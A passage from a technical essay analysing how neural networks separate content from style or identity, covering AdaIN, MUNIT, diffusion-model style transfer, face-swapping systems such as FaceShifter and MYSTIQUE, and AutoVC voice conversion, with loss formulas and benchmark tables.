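where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over positions. If the photograph's channel is (1, 3, 1, 3), its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's is (10, 10, 4, 4), the values are 7 and 3. The result is (4, 10, 4, 10), which has the photograph's pattern and the painting's mean and spread. A decoder then turns the altered channels back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained only the decoder and kept VGG fixed as the encoder. The system handles new styles without retraining,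 and runs nearly a thousand times as fast as the original search over pixels. (Some face-swapping networks later used AdaIN to insert a person's identity.)

In the example, AdaIN adds 3 where the photograph's response is low and 7 where it is high, so adding a single style vector could not have the same effect. AdaIN is closer to Tenenbaum and Freeman's bilinear model, with the normalised photograph as the content vector and the style as a matrix that can only stretch and shift each channel. This leaves only two numbers per channel to estimate, which may be why one painting is enough, whereas an unrestricted style matrix failed to complete a font.

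AdaIN also differs from Gatys and colleagues' formula in treating correlations between channels as content rather than style. It stretches and shifts each channel, which doesn't change those correlations. If blue and curved strokes coincide in the photograph, they still coincide after AdaIN, even if the painting keeps them apart. The difference may be small in practice, since Huang and Belongie got similar results when they trained the decoder with a Gram loss.

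They also tested whether normalising a channel really removes style. Earlier style-transfer networks worked better when they normalised each picture separately than when they normalised a whole batch together. The advantage remained when all the training pictures had the same contrast, but shrank greatly when another style-transfer network had first redrawn them all in one style. The test is somewhat circular because the network that redrew the pictures had learned from a loss on feature statistics. The result therefore mainly shows that a channel's mean and spread account for much of what such networks change.

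### MUNIT builds the split into the network

*Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* applies the same idea by representing each image with a content code shared across domains and a style code specific to its domain. To turn a leopard into a domestic cat, its system, MUNIT, gives the cat decoder the leopard's content code and a cat style code, which can be random or come from an example picture.

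The MUNIT paper defines content as spatial structure and style as how that structure is rendered, and the architecture enforces much of this definition. The content encoder removes each channel's mean and variance through normalisation. The style encoder averages over all positions, which makes it hard for the style code to carry layout. The decoder uses AdaIN, with a scale and shift calculated from the style code. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (2020) attributes MUNIT's separation of content and style to biases in both its design and its training.

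The system is trained to reconstruct images, to recover both codes from a translated image, and to make translations that a second network can't distinguish from real pictures. At the optimum, the content codes of the two domains have the same distribution. But in Szabó and colleagues' car example, the mirrored viewing angles also had matching distributions, yet the codes meant different things for the two types of car.

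In MUNIT, the choice of decoder determines whether the output is a leopard or a cat. The style code covers only variation within one species, and at the optimum, style codes in both domains follow the same bell-shaped distribution. Part of what changes in a translation is therefore stored in the decoder's weights, as it is in a deepfake.

### Labels can choose the split

Gatys and colleagues write that a network trained to recognise objects "automatically learns image representations that allow the separation of image content from style". The network learned its features without style labels, but the researchers chose the Gram matrix, the layers and the weighting. *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style* (2016) calls similarity in content and in style "vaguely defined" and treats the formulas as proposed definitions.

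*Disentangling Style and Content in Anime Illustrations* (Xiang and Li, 2019) argues that no fixed statistic could define style for every task. Colour is part of the style when we turn a daytime photograph into a night scene, but when we turn a photograph into an oil painting, we may want to keep its colours and change only the brushwork. A caricaturist's style lies largely in which facial features they exaggerate, and these distortions can span too much of the face for local texture statistics to capture.

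Their own method uses labels to define the split. It learns one vector for each label and trains an encoder to produce a code containing everything else needed to reconstruct the picture. To keep the labelled factor out of the code, they combine the code with a different label's vector and train a classifier to guess the original label from the resulting image, while training the encoder to make the classifier fail.

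They tested this on 402,953 handwritten digits by 3,579 people, labelling only the writer in one experiment and only the digit in another. The table shows how often a simple classifier could identify the digit or the writer from the first two or first eight numbers of the encoder's code. Chance accuracy is about 10% for digits and 0.03% for writers.

| Label used in training | Digit, 2 numbers | Digit, 8 numbers | Writer, 2 numbers | Writer, 8 numbers |
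|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 94% | 94% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| Digit | 13% | 23% | 0.53% | 1.54% |
| None (ordinary autoencoder) | 70% | 95% | 0.08% | 0.49% |

The same method made the digit the content in one experiment and removed it from the code in the other. In both, the encoder's code also captured how one person's handwriting varies when writing the same digit twice, because no label covered that variation. Labels can't impose every possible split, and it helped here that writer and digit vary independently in this collection.

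With digit labels, the classifier's accuracy in identifying the digit rose from 13% to 23% when it was given eight numbers instead of two. The full code had 160 numbers, and the classifier treated the coordinates as independent within each class. A better classifier using the whole code might well be more accurate, so these figures don't establish that the information is separated.

The main experiment used 106,814 anime portraits by 1,139 artists, with the artist as the label. An ordinary classifier attributed 86.65% of the generated pictures to the intended artist, but a classifier trained to reject the generator's imitations attributed only 14.37% to that artist. Xiang and Li explain that an ordinary classifier may need only the hair to tell artists apart, so it can miss badly drawn eyes. Eye colour and expression, which are part of the content, sometimes changed with the style. Xiang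 and Li suspect that small features matter too little in a loss averaged over pixels. This is also a plausible reason why face swaps get gaze wrong.

### Are trained features already organised?

One reply is that the designer's formula may be simple only because training has already separated content from appearance. Gatys and colleagues suggest something like this. To recognise a dog in any light or setting, a network must ignore many changes in appearance, so a representation that separates the two would help. If this explains style transfer, an untrained network should do much worse.

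In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) used an untrained VGG to generate textures and transfer style. Gatys and colleagues had earlier got only noise when they tried to make textures with an untrained network, but He and colleagues suspected that the layers' contributions to the loss were badly scaled. After rescaling them, they produced convincing style transfers and textures almost indistinguishable from those of the trained network. The trained network was slightly better on neatly arranged textures.

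However, their weights were not entirely random, because for each layer they drew several sets and kept the one that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) objected to this selection in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*. They used purely random weights and found that VGG could still transfer style. ResNet, a newer network that is better at recognising objects, did worse than VGG whether or not it was trained.

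They traced most of the problem to ResNet's shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Removing the shortcuts greatly improved the pictures, and adding them to a VGG-like network ruined its pictures. Shortcuts let a few responses grow very large, so a few entries dominate the Gram matrix and the optimisation does little to match the rest. Smoothing the responses before computing the loss largely fixed this. When people were asked which of two images looked more like the style picture, they picked the smoothed random ResNet's over the random VGG's 76.7% of the time.

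Wang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than learned weights. Their user study supports this only indirectly, because participants never compared a trained network with a random one and were asked only about style. The search usually starts from the content picture, which Wang and colleagues note can make the content loss almost unnecessary, so good layout in the result is weak evidence of how the network represents content.

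Texture synthesis may not even need a deep network. The shallow, untrained networks in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel, Gatys and Bethge, 2016) sometimes matched or beat the best texture models of the time, though their results were less varied. For texture, much of the separation therefore seems to come from applying the same filters everywhere and summing over positions, which discards layout regardless of what the filters have learned. These experiments don't test the parts of style that go beyond texture, such as how an artist draws eyes, and training could matter much more for those.

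### Reference pictures in diffusion models

Current style transfer mostly uses diffusion models, and the reply about trained features is stronger here. Many systems encode the reference picture with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and give the encoding to the generator. A common failure is content leakage, where, for example, a teapot requested in the style of a picture of a car comes out partly car-shaped.

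B-LoRA (2024) tries to separate content from style using the observation that some blocks of the diffusion model SDXL affect content more and others style more. It trains a small addition to the weights for each kind of block. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) found this division too coarse, since B-LoRA could not recover the subject of a stylised picture as it ordinarily looks. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) found that B-LoRA's two blocks did not capture the background and added a third place to train. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) assigns content and style to non-overlapping sets of layers before training. Any separation between the trained additions then partly reflects that assignment, so it is weak evidence that the original model separated content from style.

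Other work looks for directions in CLIP's codes. Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, assume that the code of a picture with content $c$ and style $s$ is roughly a sum,

$$z = \mu + a_c + b_s + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the average code and $\varepsilon$ is an error. This is the additive code of the two-speaker example with noise. They fit the vectors to pictures labelled for both factors, find a content subspace and a style subspace, and subtract the content part from the reference picture's code. Their full system reduced a measure of leakage by 29.5% compared with earlier stylisation methods.

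The result suggests that the additive model is useful, but it doesn't show that content and style are orthogonal in CLIP. Le and colleagues remove the content subspace from the style vectors before computing the style subspace, so the two subspaces would be orthogonal for any data.

Zhou and Chen (2026), in *CLeaR*, need no such labels. They describe the reference picture in words, generate a new picture from the description, and encode it to get a content vector $f_c$. From the reference's own code $f$ they keep the part at right angles to it:

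$$f_s = f - \frac{f \cdot f_c}{\lVert f_c \rVert^2}\, f_c.$$

The projection removes one direction, so content stored elsewhere remains, like the duplicated speaker coordinate. The generated picture also has a style, so the projection may remove some style as well. Zhou and Chen combine the results from five vision networks, because each encodes style and content differently. On 2,920 pairs of styles and prompts, their full system improved one leakage score by 60.7% over the strongest earlier method, but improved a language model's ratings by only about 8%.

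Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStyle*, made leakage easier to detect by pairing 24 reference pictures with ten prompts for unrelated subjects. They counted an output as leaked if CLIP rated it closer to the reference's subject than to the requested one. Some of their results were:

| Method | Outputs with leakage | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 100% | 0.518 |
| InstantStyle | 36.4% | 0.361 |
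| StyleAligned | 25.8% | 0.399 |
| SafeStyle | 0.8% | 0.474 |
| CleanStyle | 0% | 0.349 |
| StyleID | 0% | 0.276 |

Some content can leak even when the score is 0%, because a teapot with a few car parts would still count as a teapot. The similarity score is also flawed because copying raises it, which is how Yang and colleagues explain IP-Adapter's high value.

They also report that the content and style subspaces overlap. Some overlap is expected between any two subspaces estimated from data, so the results of removing the content subspace are more informative. Removing it cut leakage from 27.9% to 0.8% but also lowered style similarity from 0.485 to 0.445. Part of that drop could reflect reduced copying. When they kept the directions shared with style, similarity rose to 0.530, though some of the rise may occur because their formula can also amplify the style part.

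Sparing those directions left leakage at 16.7%. Adjusting the spatial scale at which the reference acted on the generator cut it to 2.9%. Capping how far the reference could change the generator's activity then reduced it to 0.8%, with similarity at 0.474. The right limit may differ from picture to picture. *Only-Style* (2025), which shares style differently, found that no fixed strength worked consistently. It checks each patch of the output for traces of the reference's subject, then adjusts the strength.

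## Face swapping with an identity vector

In face swapping, the *source* is the picture of the person to insert, and the *target* is the picture that receives the new face and should otherwise stay the same. A system can insert people who were not in its training data if it can represent each of them with a vector, much as AdaIN represents a new painting by the mean and spread of its channels. This vector usually comes from a face-recognition network. A second encoder encodes the target's expression, pose, lighting and background, and a generator combines the two representations.

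This design gives identity and content separate inputs, but it doesn't always separate them fully. In practice, the identity vector can also carry the source's expression, and the attribute code can carry the target's identity.

### FaceShifter and SimSwap

*FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019) is an influential version of the design. Its identity encoder is ArcFace, an existing recognition network whose pretrained weights stay fixed. Its attribute encoder turns the target into feature maps at eight levels, which keep layout details that a single vector would lose.

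Each layer of the generator normalises its features to $\bar h$ and then computes an attribute version $A$ and an identity version $I$:

$$A = \gamma_{att} \otimes \bar h + \beta_{att}, \qquad I = \gamma_{id} \otimes \bar h + \beta_{id}, \qquad h_{out} = (1 - M) \otimes A + M \otimes I,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry. The identity vector sets one scale and one shift per channel, as in AdaIN, so they are the same at every position. The attribute code sets a separate scale and shift at each position. The mask $M$, with values between 0 and 1, determines the mixture. If $A$ is 4 and $I$ is 10 at some position, a mask value of 0.25 gives 5.5. In the middle layers of the trained generator, the mask gave identity most weight around the eyes, the mouth and the contour of the face.

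The training loss for a swapped image $Y$, made from source $X_s$ and target $X_t$, is

$$L = L_{adv} + 10\,L_{att} + 5\,L_{id} + 10\,L_{rec},$$

$$L_{id} = 1 - \cos\big(z_{id}(Y), z_{id}(X_s)\big), \qquad L_{att} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lVert z^k_{att}(Y) - z^k_{att}(X_t)\rVert^2.$$

$L_{adv}$ measures realism, and $L_{rec}$ compares pixels when the source and target are the same picture. They are different pictures in 80% of the training examples, so the training loss is computed on swapped faces, unlike in the original deepfake autoencoder.

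However, the attribute encoder learns along with the generator, without labels. If it encodes the target's jawline, the generator can lower $L_{att}$ by keeping that jawline. Li, Bao and colleagues examined the attribute codes by finding the training faces with the most similar codes. The matches shared head pose, hair colour, expression and even sunglasses, which shows that the codes contain attributes but not that they exclude identity.

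The swaps were much better than the autoencoder's. A different recognition network matched each swapped face to the closest real video frame, and that frame came from the right source video 97.38% of the time, against 81.96% for the autoencoder. Pose error also fell from 4.14 to 2.96, and expression error from 2.57 to 2.06.

SimSwap, another widely used system, also takes its identity vector from a recognition network. According to the 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, it uses AdaIN to insert the vector between the encoder and the decoder, whereas FaceShifter inserts it throughout the generator. *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos* (2025) explains that SimSwap adds a "weak feature matching" loss to keep the target's expression and gaze.

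### Why a recognition vector should ignore expression

ArcFace's own training gives a reason to expect its vectors to contain only identity. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, turn each face picture into 512 numbers and rescale them to a fixed length, so only the vector's direction from the origin matters. Each person $j$ in the training data has a centre, which is also a direction. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between a picture's vector and centre $j$, and $y$ is the person actually shown, the loss for that picture is

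$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

with $s = 64$ and a margin $m$ of 0.5 radians, or about 28.6°.

Suppose a picture lies 40° from the correct centre and 60° from the only other centre. Without the margin, the loss is almost zero because the picture is already much closer to the correct centre. With the margin, the correct centre counts as 68.6° away, and the loss rises to about 8.7. Training therefore has to pull each person's pictures closer together or push different people further apart. If smiling moves a picture away from its person's centre, weights that reduce the smile's effect lower the loss.

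But the loss doesn't require all pictures of a person to have the same vector. In a trained ArcFace network, Deng and colleagues found that training pictures were on average 38° from their own person's mean vector, which was about 66° from the nearest other person's mean. If smiling accounts for all 38° and turns the vector at right angles to the path towards that neighbour, the smiling picture is 71° from the neighbour's mean, since $\cos 38° \times \cos 66° \approx \cos 71°$. The margin raises the picture's angle from its own mean to only 67°, so the loss is close to zero and training does little to remove the smile from the vector. A 512-dimensional space allows many such sideways movements.

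Deng and colleagues also report that differences in pose and age noticeably increased the angles between pictures of the same person, so the network had not fully discarded these factors.

(In this space each person has their own direction from the origin, so there is no single line along which "identity" varies. Wilson, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality*, make use of this by rotating a person's identity vector through a chosen angle to produce an avatar with a different identity.)

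### What identity vectors contain

Li, Smith and Huber (2023), in *ID2image*, tested directly whether recognition vectors contain only identity. They trained small neural networks on about 188,000 celebrity photographs to predict other properties of a picture from its vector alone, then tested them on 15,000. The vectors came from ArcFace and from a network trained on the VGGFace2 collection.

| Prediction from | Smiling | Hat | Glasses | Landmark error | Colour error |
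|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 vector | 91.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 9.3% | 2.68 |
| ArcFace vector | 81.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 7.3% | 2.45 |
| The picture itself | 92% | 99% | 99% | 8.2% | 0 |
| Always the same guess | 50.4% | 96.7% | 94.0% | 11% | 2.97 |

The landmark error is the average distance between the predicted and true positions of points on the face, as a percentage of the distance between the eyes.

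The smiling column is the most informative because guessing is right only half the time. The VGGFace2 vector predicted smiling almost as well as the picture did, and ArcFace's vector was clearly worse but still far above chance. The hat column is less informative because few people wear hats, and always answering "no hat" would match ArcFace's 96.7%. Landmark positions depend on both pose and face shape, so that column is harder to interpret.

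If the same celebrity appears in both the training and the test pictures and smiles in nearly all of them, identity alone is enough to predict a smile. This is unlikely to account for all of the 91%, but it could account for some of it.

In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on people absent from training. They tried to predict 113 attributes from the vectors of ArcFace and another recognition network, FaceNet. They called an attribute predictable if accuracy exceeded 90% on the half of the predictions in which their classifier was most confident, and easily predictable if it exceeded 90% on all of them. (They adjusted accuracy so that always guessing the more common answer would score only 50%.) Of the 113 attributes, 74 were predictable, and 39 of these were easily predictable. The easy ones included hairstyles, beards, make-up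 and glasses, all of which can change from one day to the next. For one of their two picture collections, they had first removed about half of the labels as unclear, so some of these results apply only to clear cases. As with any probe, failure to predict the other attributes doesn't show that the vectors lack that information.

Networks that are better at recognising people can also carry more of this extra information. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, studied four networks that recognise people from pictures of their whole bodies. Linear classifiers could predict gender, viewpoint and even the dataset a picture came from using the networks' representations. Predictions of gender and viewpoint were more accurate for the networks that were better at identifying people. Viewpoint doesn't help to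 tell people apart as gender does, but perhaps a network has to represent it to compare a front view with a side view, much as Tenenbaum and Freeman's algorithm had to estimate the speaker to recognise the vowel. The pattern rests on only four networks, though, and the two strongest also had extra training and a different architecture from the other two.

Metz and colleagues also found that identification often improved, sometimes substantially, when they deleted the directions along which the vectors varied most. Those directions may carry much of the non-identity information, which would mean that it is partly separated from identity in the geometry of the vectors. They may also carry traits that many people share, which do little to distinguish one person from another.

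For face swapping, the extra information in the identity vector creates a conflict between the loss terms. $L_{id}$ compares whole identity vectors, so if the source is smiling and the target is serious, adding a slight smile to the swap could lower $L_{id}$ while raising $L_{att}$.

The identity vector probably pulls the swapped face only weakly towards the source's expression. Li, Smith and Huber adjusted the input of a face generator until the generated picture's identity vector matched a given one. The resulting faces showed the right person but often had the wrong pose, expression or lighting. A smile therefore contributes little to the distance between identity vectors, even though a trained classifier can detect it in them.

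### The target's face leaks through skip connections

Leakage from the target into the swap is a bigger problem. In *Reinforced Disentanglement for Face Swapping without Skip Connection*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace part of it to the *skip connections* in FaceShifter and many of its successors. These connections bypass the bottleneck by copying detailed features from the early layers of the target's encoder to the generator. The copied features help reproduce hair and background, but they also contain the shape of the target's face.

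To test this, Ren and colleagues removed the skip connections from FaceShifter. Identity improved, but pose and expression got worse. The table compares this version and three other systems with the original FaceShifter, using a plus sign for better and a minus sign for worse. The last three columns give the scores, where available.

| System | Skip connections | Identity | Pose | Expression | Source found | Pose error | Expression error |
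|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceShifter | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.38% | 0.195 | 5.467 |
| FaceShifter, modified | No | +8% | −24% | −48% | – | – | – |
| HifiFace | Yes | +5% | −7% | +0.3% | 98.48% | 0.216 | 5.474 |
| InfoSwap | Yes | +10% | −77% | −11% | 99.67% | 0.441 | 5.733 |
| SimSwap | No | −19% | +9% | +23% | 92.83% | 0.167 | 4.943 |

The percentages seem to be each system's difference from FaceShifter divided by the gap between the best and worst of the ten methods in the paper's main comparison. If so, InfoSwap's 10% gain in identity is only 2.3 percentage points, and SimSwap's 19% loss in identity is about 4.6 percentage points. InfoSwap's 77% loss on pose is still large, because its pose error more than doubled.

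InfoSwap's results arise because it takes the target's attributes from a recognition network, after masking out the features most relevant to identity. Training has already suppressed much of that network's information about pose and expression, so the remaining features describe them poorly. This is consistent with the *ID2image* result, because detecting a smile takes far less information than redrawing it.

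SimSwap has no skip connections but still scored lower on identity than FaceShifter, so skip connections can't be the only cause of leakage. Ren and colleagues attribute SimSwap's lower score to its feature matching loss, which preserves the target's attributes but reduces similarity to the source.

The face-swapping system WSC-swap has no skip connections and uses two encoders to represent the target. One encodes the pose and expression of the face. A separate network is trained to predict the target's identity vector from this code, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The other encodes the hair and background, and is trained to match the output of an encoder that receives the target with the face masked out.

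Removing the skip connections from an early version of WSC-swap raised the average cosine similarity between the swap and the source from 0.571 to 0.726. Swaps of one source into different targets also became more alike in identity, with their average similarity rising from 0.610 to 0.735. This second score is a useful test of leakage, because traces of the targets' identities would make the swaps differ. Training the face encoder to keep pose and expression but hide identity raised the scores only slightly, to 0.741 and 0.758. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the skip connections, which had let information bypass the bottleneck. The encoder for hair and background then restored most of the pixel-level detail that these changes had lost. Swaps from the full system were matched to the right source 99.88% of the time, with a pose error of 0.146 and an expression error of 5.290,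 better than FaceShifter on all three measures.

These measurements of the output don't establish that the face encoder's code contains no identity information, since the network trained to find identity in that code may have been too weak to detect it.

### BlendFace changes the identity encoder

A recognition network can learn to rely on hair, because using it lowers the recognition loss when most of a person's training photographs show the same hairstyle. In a face swap, the hair should come from the target, so an identity loss that responds to hair conflicts with the attribute loss.

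BlendFace keeps the general design but changes the identity encoder's training data. Cheng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns from pictures whose attributes, such as hairstyle, have been replaced, so these attributes no longer indicate who the person is. This addresses unwanted information in the source's vector but doesn't directly remove the target's identity from the attribute code. BlendFace's swaps still followed the target's jawline closely, scoring 0.86 on Cheng and colleagues' leakage scale, where 1 means that the swap copies the target's jawline.

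### How well current systems preserve both

Transferring identity can conflict with keeping the target's attributes. As Li and colleagues point out in their survey, a system that returned the target unchanged would have no pose or expression error but would transfer no identity. One system can still outperform another on both. In their benchmark of 14 systems, InsightFace's system outperformed BlendFace on every measure. On 4,500 pairs of ordinary videos, it achieved 96.92% identity retrieval, a pose error of 2.84 and an expression error of 2.64, against BlendFace's 73.35%, 3.28 and 3.08. SimSwap had the lowest pose error, 2.14, with 90.00% retrieval.

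Rankings vary a lot between tests. FaceShifter reached only 66.41% in this benchmark, far below SimSwap, though it scored higher than SimSwap on identity in Ren and colleagues' comparison. The survey used publicly available models, so the released version of FaceShifter may partly explain the low score. Its images were also the least realistic of the 14 systems tested.

Identity is harder to transfer when source and target differ in pose, expression or lighting. In a test with such differences, retrieval fell from 96.92% to 95.14% for InsightFace, from 90.00% to 81.50% for SimSwap and from 73.70% to 55.82% for MegaFS. Some of the decline may come from the recognition network used for scoring, which may also be less reliable on such pictures.

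A more recent comparison by Cheng and colleagues includes human judgements and measures of jaw shape. It covers their own system, MYSTIQUE, and two diffusion-based systems, Face-Adapter and the 2026 video system DreamID-V. They used rendered characters with known face shapes for the two jawline measures and mainly photographs for the others.

| System | Recognition score | Raters preferring MYSTIQUE | Expression error | Pose error | Jawline leakage | Jawline error |
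|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper (InsightFace) | 0.715 | 98% | 0.258 | 2.70° | 0.81 | 0.116 |
| SimSwap | 0.500 | 97% | 0.243 | 2.03° | 0.95 | 0.125 |
| BlendFace | 0.487 | 92% | 0.231 | 4.42° | 0.86 | 0.119 |
| Face-Adapter | 0.501 | 73% | 0.332 | 4.38° | 0.60 | 0.138 |
| DreamID-V | 0.550 | 79% | 0.372 | 7.52° | 0.52 | 0.149 |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.601 | – | 0.253 | 3.99° | 0.34 | 0.083 |

InSwapper has the highest recognition score, above even the 0.677 for a real photograph of the source person. But in 98% of direct comparisons, raters thought MYSTIQUE's result looked more like the source. Recognition scores are insensitive to face shape, and Cheng and colleagues note that the scores also favour systems trained with the same recognition network. Their own study is limited by modest agreement between raters.

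A face swap with low leakage can still have the wrong face shape. Face-Adapter and DreamID-V followed the target's jawline less than the older systems did, but the jawlines they produced were further from the source's than the target's original jawline, which has an error of 0.128.

The attribute scores also favour systems that keep the target's face, because they compare the swap with the target and because head-pose estimates depend partly on face shape. Some of the apparent trade-off between identity and attributes may therefore come from the measurements.

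More information about the source helps only if the generator uses it. MYSTIQUE replaces the single recognition vector with a larger description built from up to 24 photographs. In a version without its measures against leakage, using 24 photographs instead of one raised the recognition score from 0.470 to 0.599. But the jawline error stayed at about 0.124, close to that of an unchanged target, because the generator was still taking the jaw from the target.

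Cheng and colleagues identify three inputs that can leak the target's identity. The expression input includes points on the face whose positions depend on its shape. The mask that marks where to draw the new face can reveal the outline of the old one, and the lighting input shows the target's face directly. MYSTIQUE's altered training inputs more than halved the leakage but barely changed its recognition score, from 0.599 to 0.616, so a researcher relying on recognition scores would have missed most of the improvement.

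Some leakage seems hard to avoid without losing content. When the expression input used only the facial points, leakage fell from 0.33 to 0.23, but the expression error rose from 0.256 to 0.375. Warping the face in the lighting input also lowered the match with the target's lighting, from 0.87 to 0.83. MYSTIQUE leaked almost as much without any lighting input, so most of the remaining leakage probably comes from the expression input and the surrounding picture. The hair and background stay fixed, and the new face has to fit them.

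## Voice conversion and the removal of the speaker

In voice conversion, as in face swapping, the input that supplies the content also carries identity, because a recording of someone's words also captures their voice. One influential approach limits how much information the content encoding can hold, so that it has room for the words but not for the voice as well.

### AutoVC's bottleneck

*AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) builds such a system from an autoencoder with two encoders. It works on spectrograms, which record the energy in 80 frequency bands 62.5 times a second. A speaker encoder $E_s$ turns recordings of a person into a vector of 256 numbers. It was trained beforehand on 3,549 speakers to place the vectors of each person's recordings close together and those of different people far apart, much as ArcFace does for faces. A content encoder $E_c$ turns the sentence into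 a small code, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the spectrogram from this code and the speaker vector.

Training involves no conversion. The system takes a recording $X_1$ and another recording $X_1'$ of the same speaker, and learns to reproduce the first:

$$\hat X_1 = D\big(E_c(X_1),\, E_s(X_1')\big), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat X_1 - X_1 \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert E_c(\hat X_1) - E_c(X_1) \rVert_1.$$

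The last term penalises output whose content code differs from the original's. To convert the sentence to another voice, one keeps the content code and replaces the speaker vector with $E_s(X_2)$, where $X_2$ is a recording of the new speaker.

The bottleneck is the size of the content code. For each half-second of speech, the spectrogram has 2,560 numbers and the code has 64.

Suppose a sentence takes 100 bits to describe once we know who is speaking, and the voice takes another 10. A 110-bit code can hold both, and the easiest way to reconstruct the recording is to copy everything. A 100-bit code has to leave out 10 bits. Leaving out the voice doesn't raise the loss, because the decoder gets it from the speaker vector, but leaving out any of the words does. Minimising the loss should therefore remove the voice first. An 80-bit code would also lose some of the words.

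With a code of exactly the right size, conversion should sound as good as reconstruction, because in both cases the decoder receives a code with no trace of a speaker, plus a speaker vector. If conversions sounded worse, one could tell from the output that the sentence came from someone else, so some trace of the original speaker must have reached the decoder.

A code that is only slightly too wide undermines this argument. If the content needs 100 bits, a 105-bit code has five left over, which is enough to tell 32 speakers apart, and the reconstruction loss does not penalize using them that way.

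Qian and colleagues compared their system with a narrower version and a much wider one by training a classifier to identify the speaker from the content code. With 40 speakers, random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Version | Numbers per second in the code | Reconstruction error | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| AutoVC | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

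The results follow the predicted pattern, but none of the three widths gives both perfect reconstruction and a code free of speaker information. AutoVC's reconstruction error is more than twice the wide version's, and the classifier still identifies the speaker from AutoVC's code almost five times as often as chance. Some of that accuracy may be memorisation, because the classifier was scored on its own training recordings. The wide version also left out the last term of the loss, so width may not explain the whole difference between the two.

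AutoVC's bottleneck compares well with adversarial training at removing speaker identity. In a test with 20 speakers, a classifier identified the speaker from AutoVC's codes with 14.2% accuracy, compared with 45.1% for codes from an earlier system whose encoder was trained specifically to defeat such a classifier.

### What the proof leaves open

Qian and colleagues also offer a proof that, for long recordings and a suitable code length, some encoder and decoder bring the loss to zero and convert perfectly. The proof establishes less about the speaker than the informal argument suggests, because it bounds the information about the speaker *per frame* of speech. Identifying one of 40 speakers takes at most 5.3 bits, however long the recording is, so a code that fully identified the speaker would also satisfy the bound for long recordings.

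In the theorem, the code also has $T^{2/3}$ more numbers than the minimum for a recording of $T$ frames. For 16 seconds of speech, or 1,000 frames, that is 100 extra numbers.

The proof does not seem to rule out conversions that change the words. This happens in the earlier example of two speakers whose four sounds lie a quarter turn apart, where every conversion is a realistic recording of the wrong sound. The encoder constructed in the proof compresses each speaker's speech separately, and nothing in the construction makes two speakers' codes for the same word agree. Real systems probably avoid this problem the way the deepfake autoencoder does, by using the same encoder weights for everyone.

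### A decoder without a speaker vector

As with face swaps, good conversions are weak evidence that the code contains no information about the speaker's identity, because the decoder can take the voice from the speaker vector and ignore any speaker information left in the code.

Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, removed this possibility by training a decoder that receives only the content code. The decoder can reproduce the original voice if the code determines it; otherwise, it generates one of the many voices compatible with the code. Any resemblance to the original speaker beyond chance must therefore come from the code.

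A speaker-verification network, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person, measured the resemblance. Its *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where it accepts strangers as often as it rejects the true speaker. A higher EER means the speaker is better hidden, and 50% is chance. The EER for real recordings was 0.5%.

They compared several kinds of code, all produced 50 times a second:

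| Code given to the decoder | Word errors | EER | Gender identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT features | 0.5% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Transcription network, 256 continuous numbers | 0.7% | 8.6% | 99.0% |
| Reconstruction bottleneck, 256 codes | 1.1% | 15.7% | 99.2% |
| ContentVec | 0.6% | 16.3% | 91.0% |
| HuBERT features, nearest of 256 clusters | 2.3% | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Transcription network, 8 continuous numbers | 2.4% | 39.7% | 71.9% |
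| Transcription bottleneck, 256 codes | 2.7% | 46.6% | 53.0% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 52.9% of the time.

The two trained bottlenecks with 256 codes both start from HuBERT features and pass on at most 8 bits per code, or 400 bits a second. The EER was 15.7% for the one trained to rebuild the features and 46.6% for the one trained to predict the letters of the transcript, so the size of a bottleneck doesn't determine what it removes. Quadrupling the number of codes changed the EERs only slightly, to 12.8% and 46.3%.

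Transcription training without a bottleneck isn't enough to remove the speaker either. Before the transcription network rounded its features to the nearest code, they were 256 continuous numbers, and the EER was only 8.6%. Cutting the features to 8 numbers raised the EER to 39.7%, even without rounding. The network doesn't need information about the voice to predict letters, but training doesn't penalise it for keeping that information when there is room.

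These results are consistent with AutoVC's argument. The reconstruction bottleneck had no speaker vector, so its code had to carry the voice for the features to be rebuilt. That may take only a few bits per second, because a voice stays much the same throughout a recording. The voice is redundant in AutoVC's code because the decoder receives it separately, and in the transcription network's because spelling doesn't depend on it. A narrow code seems to lose the speaker only when the training task doesn't require the code to carry that information.

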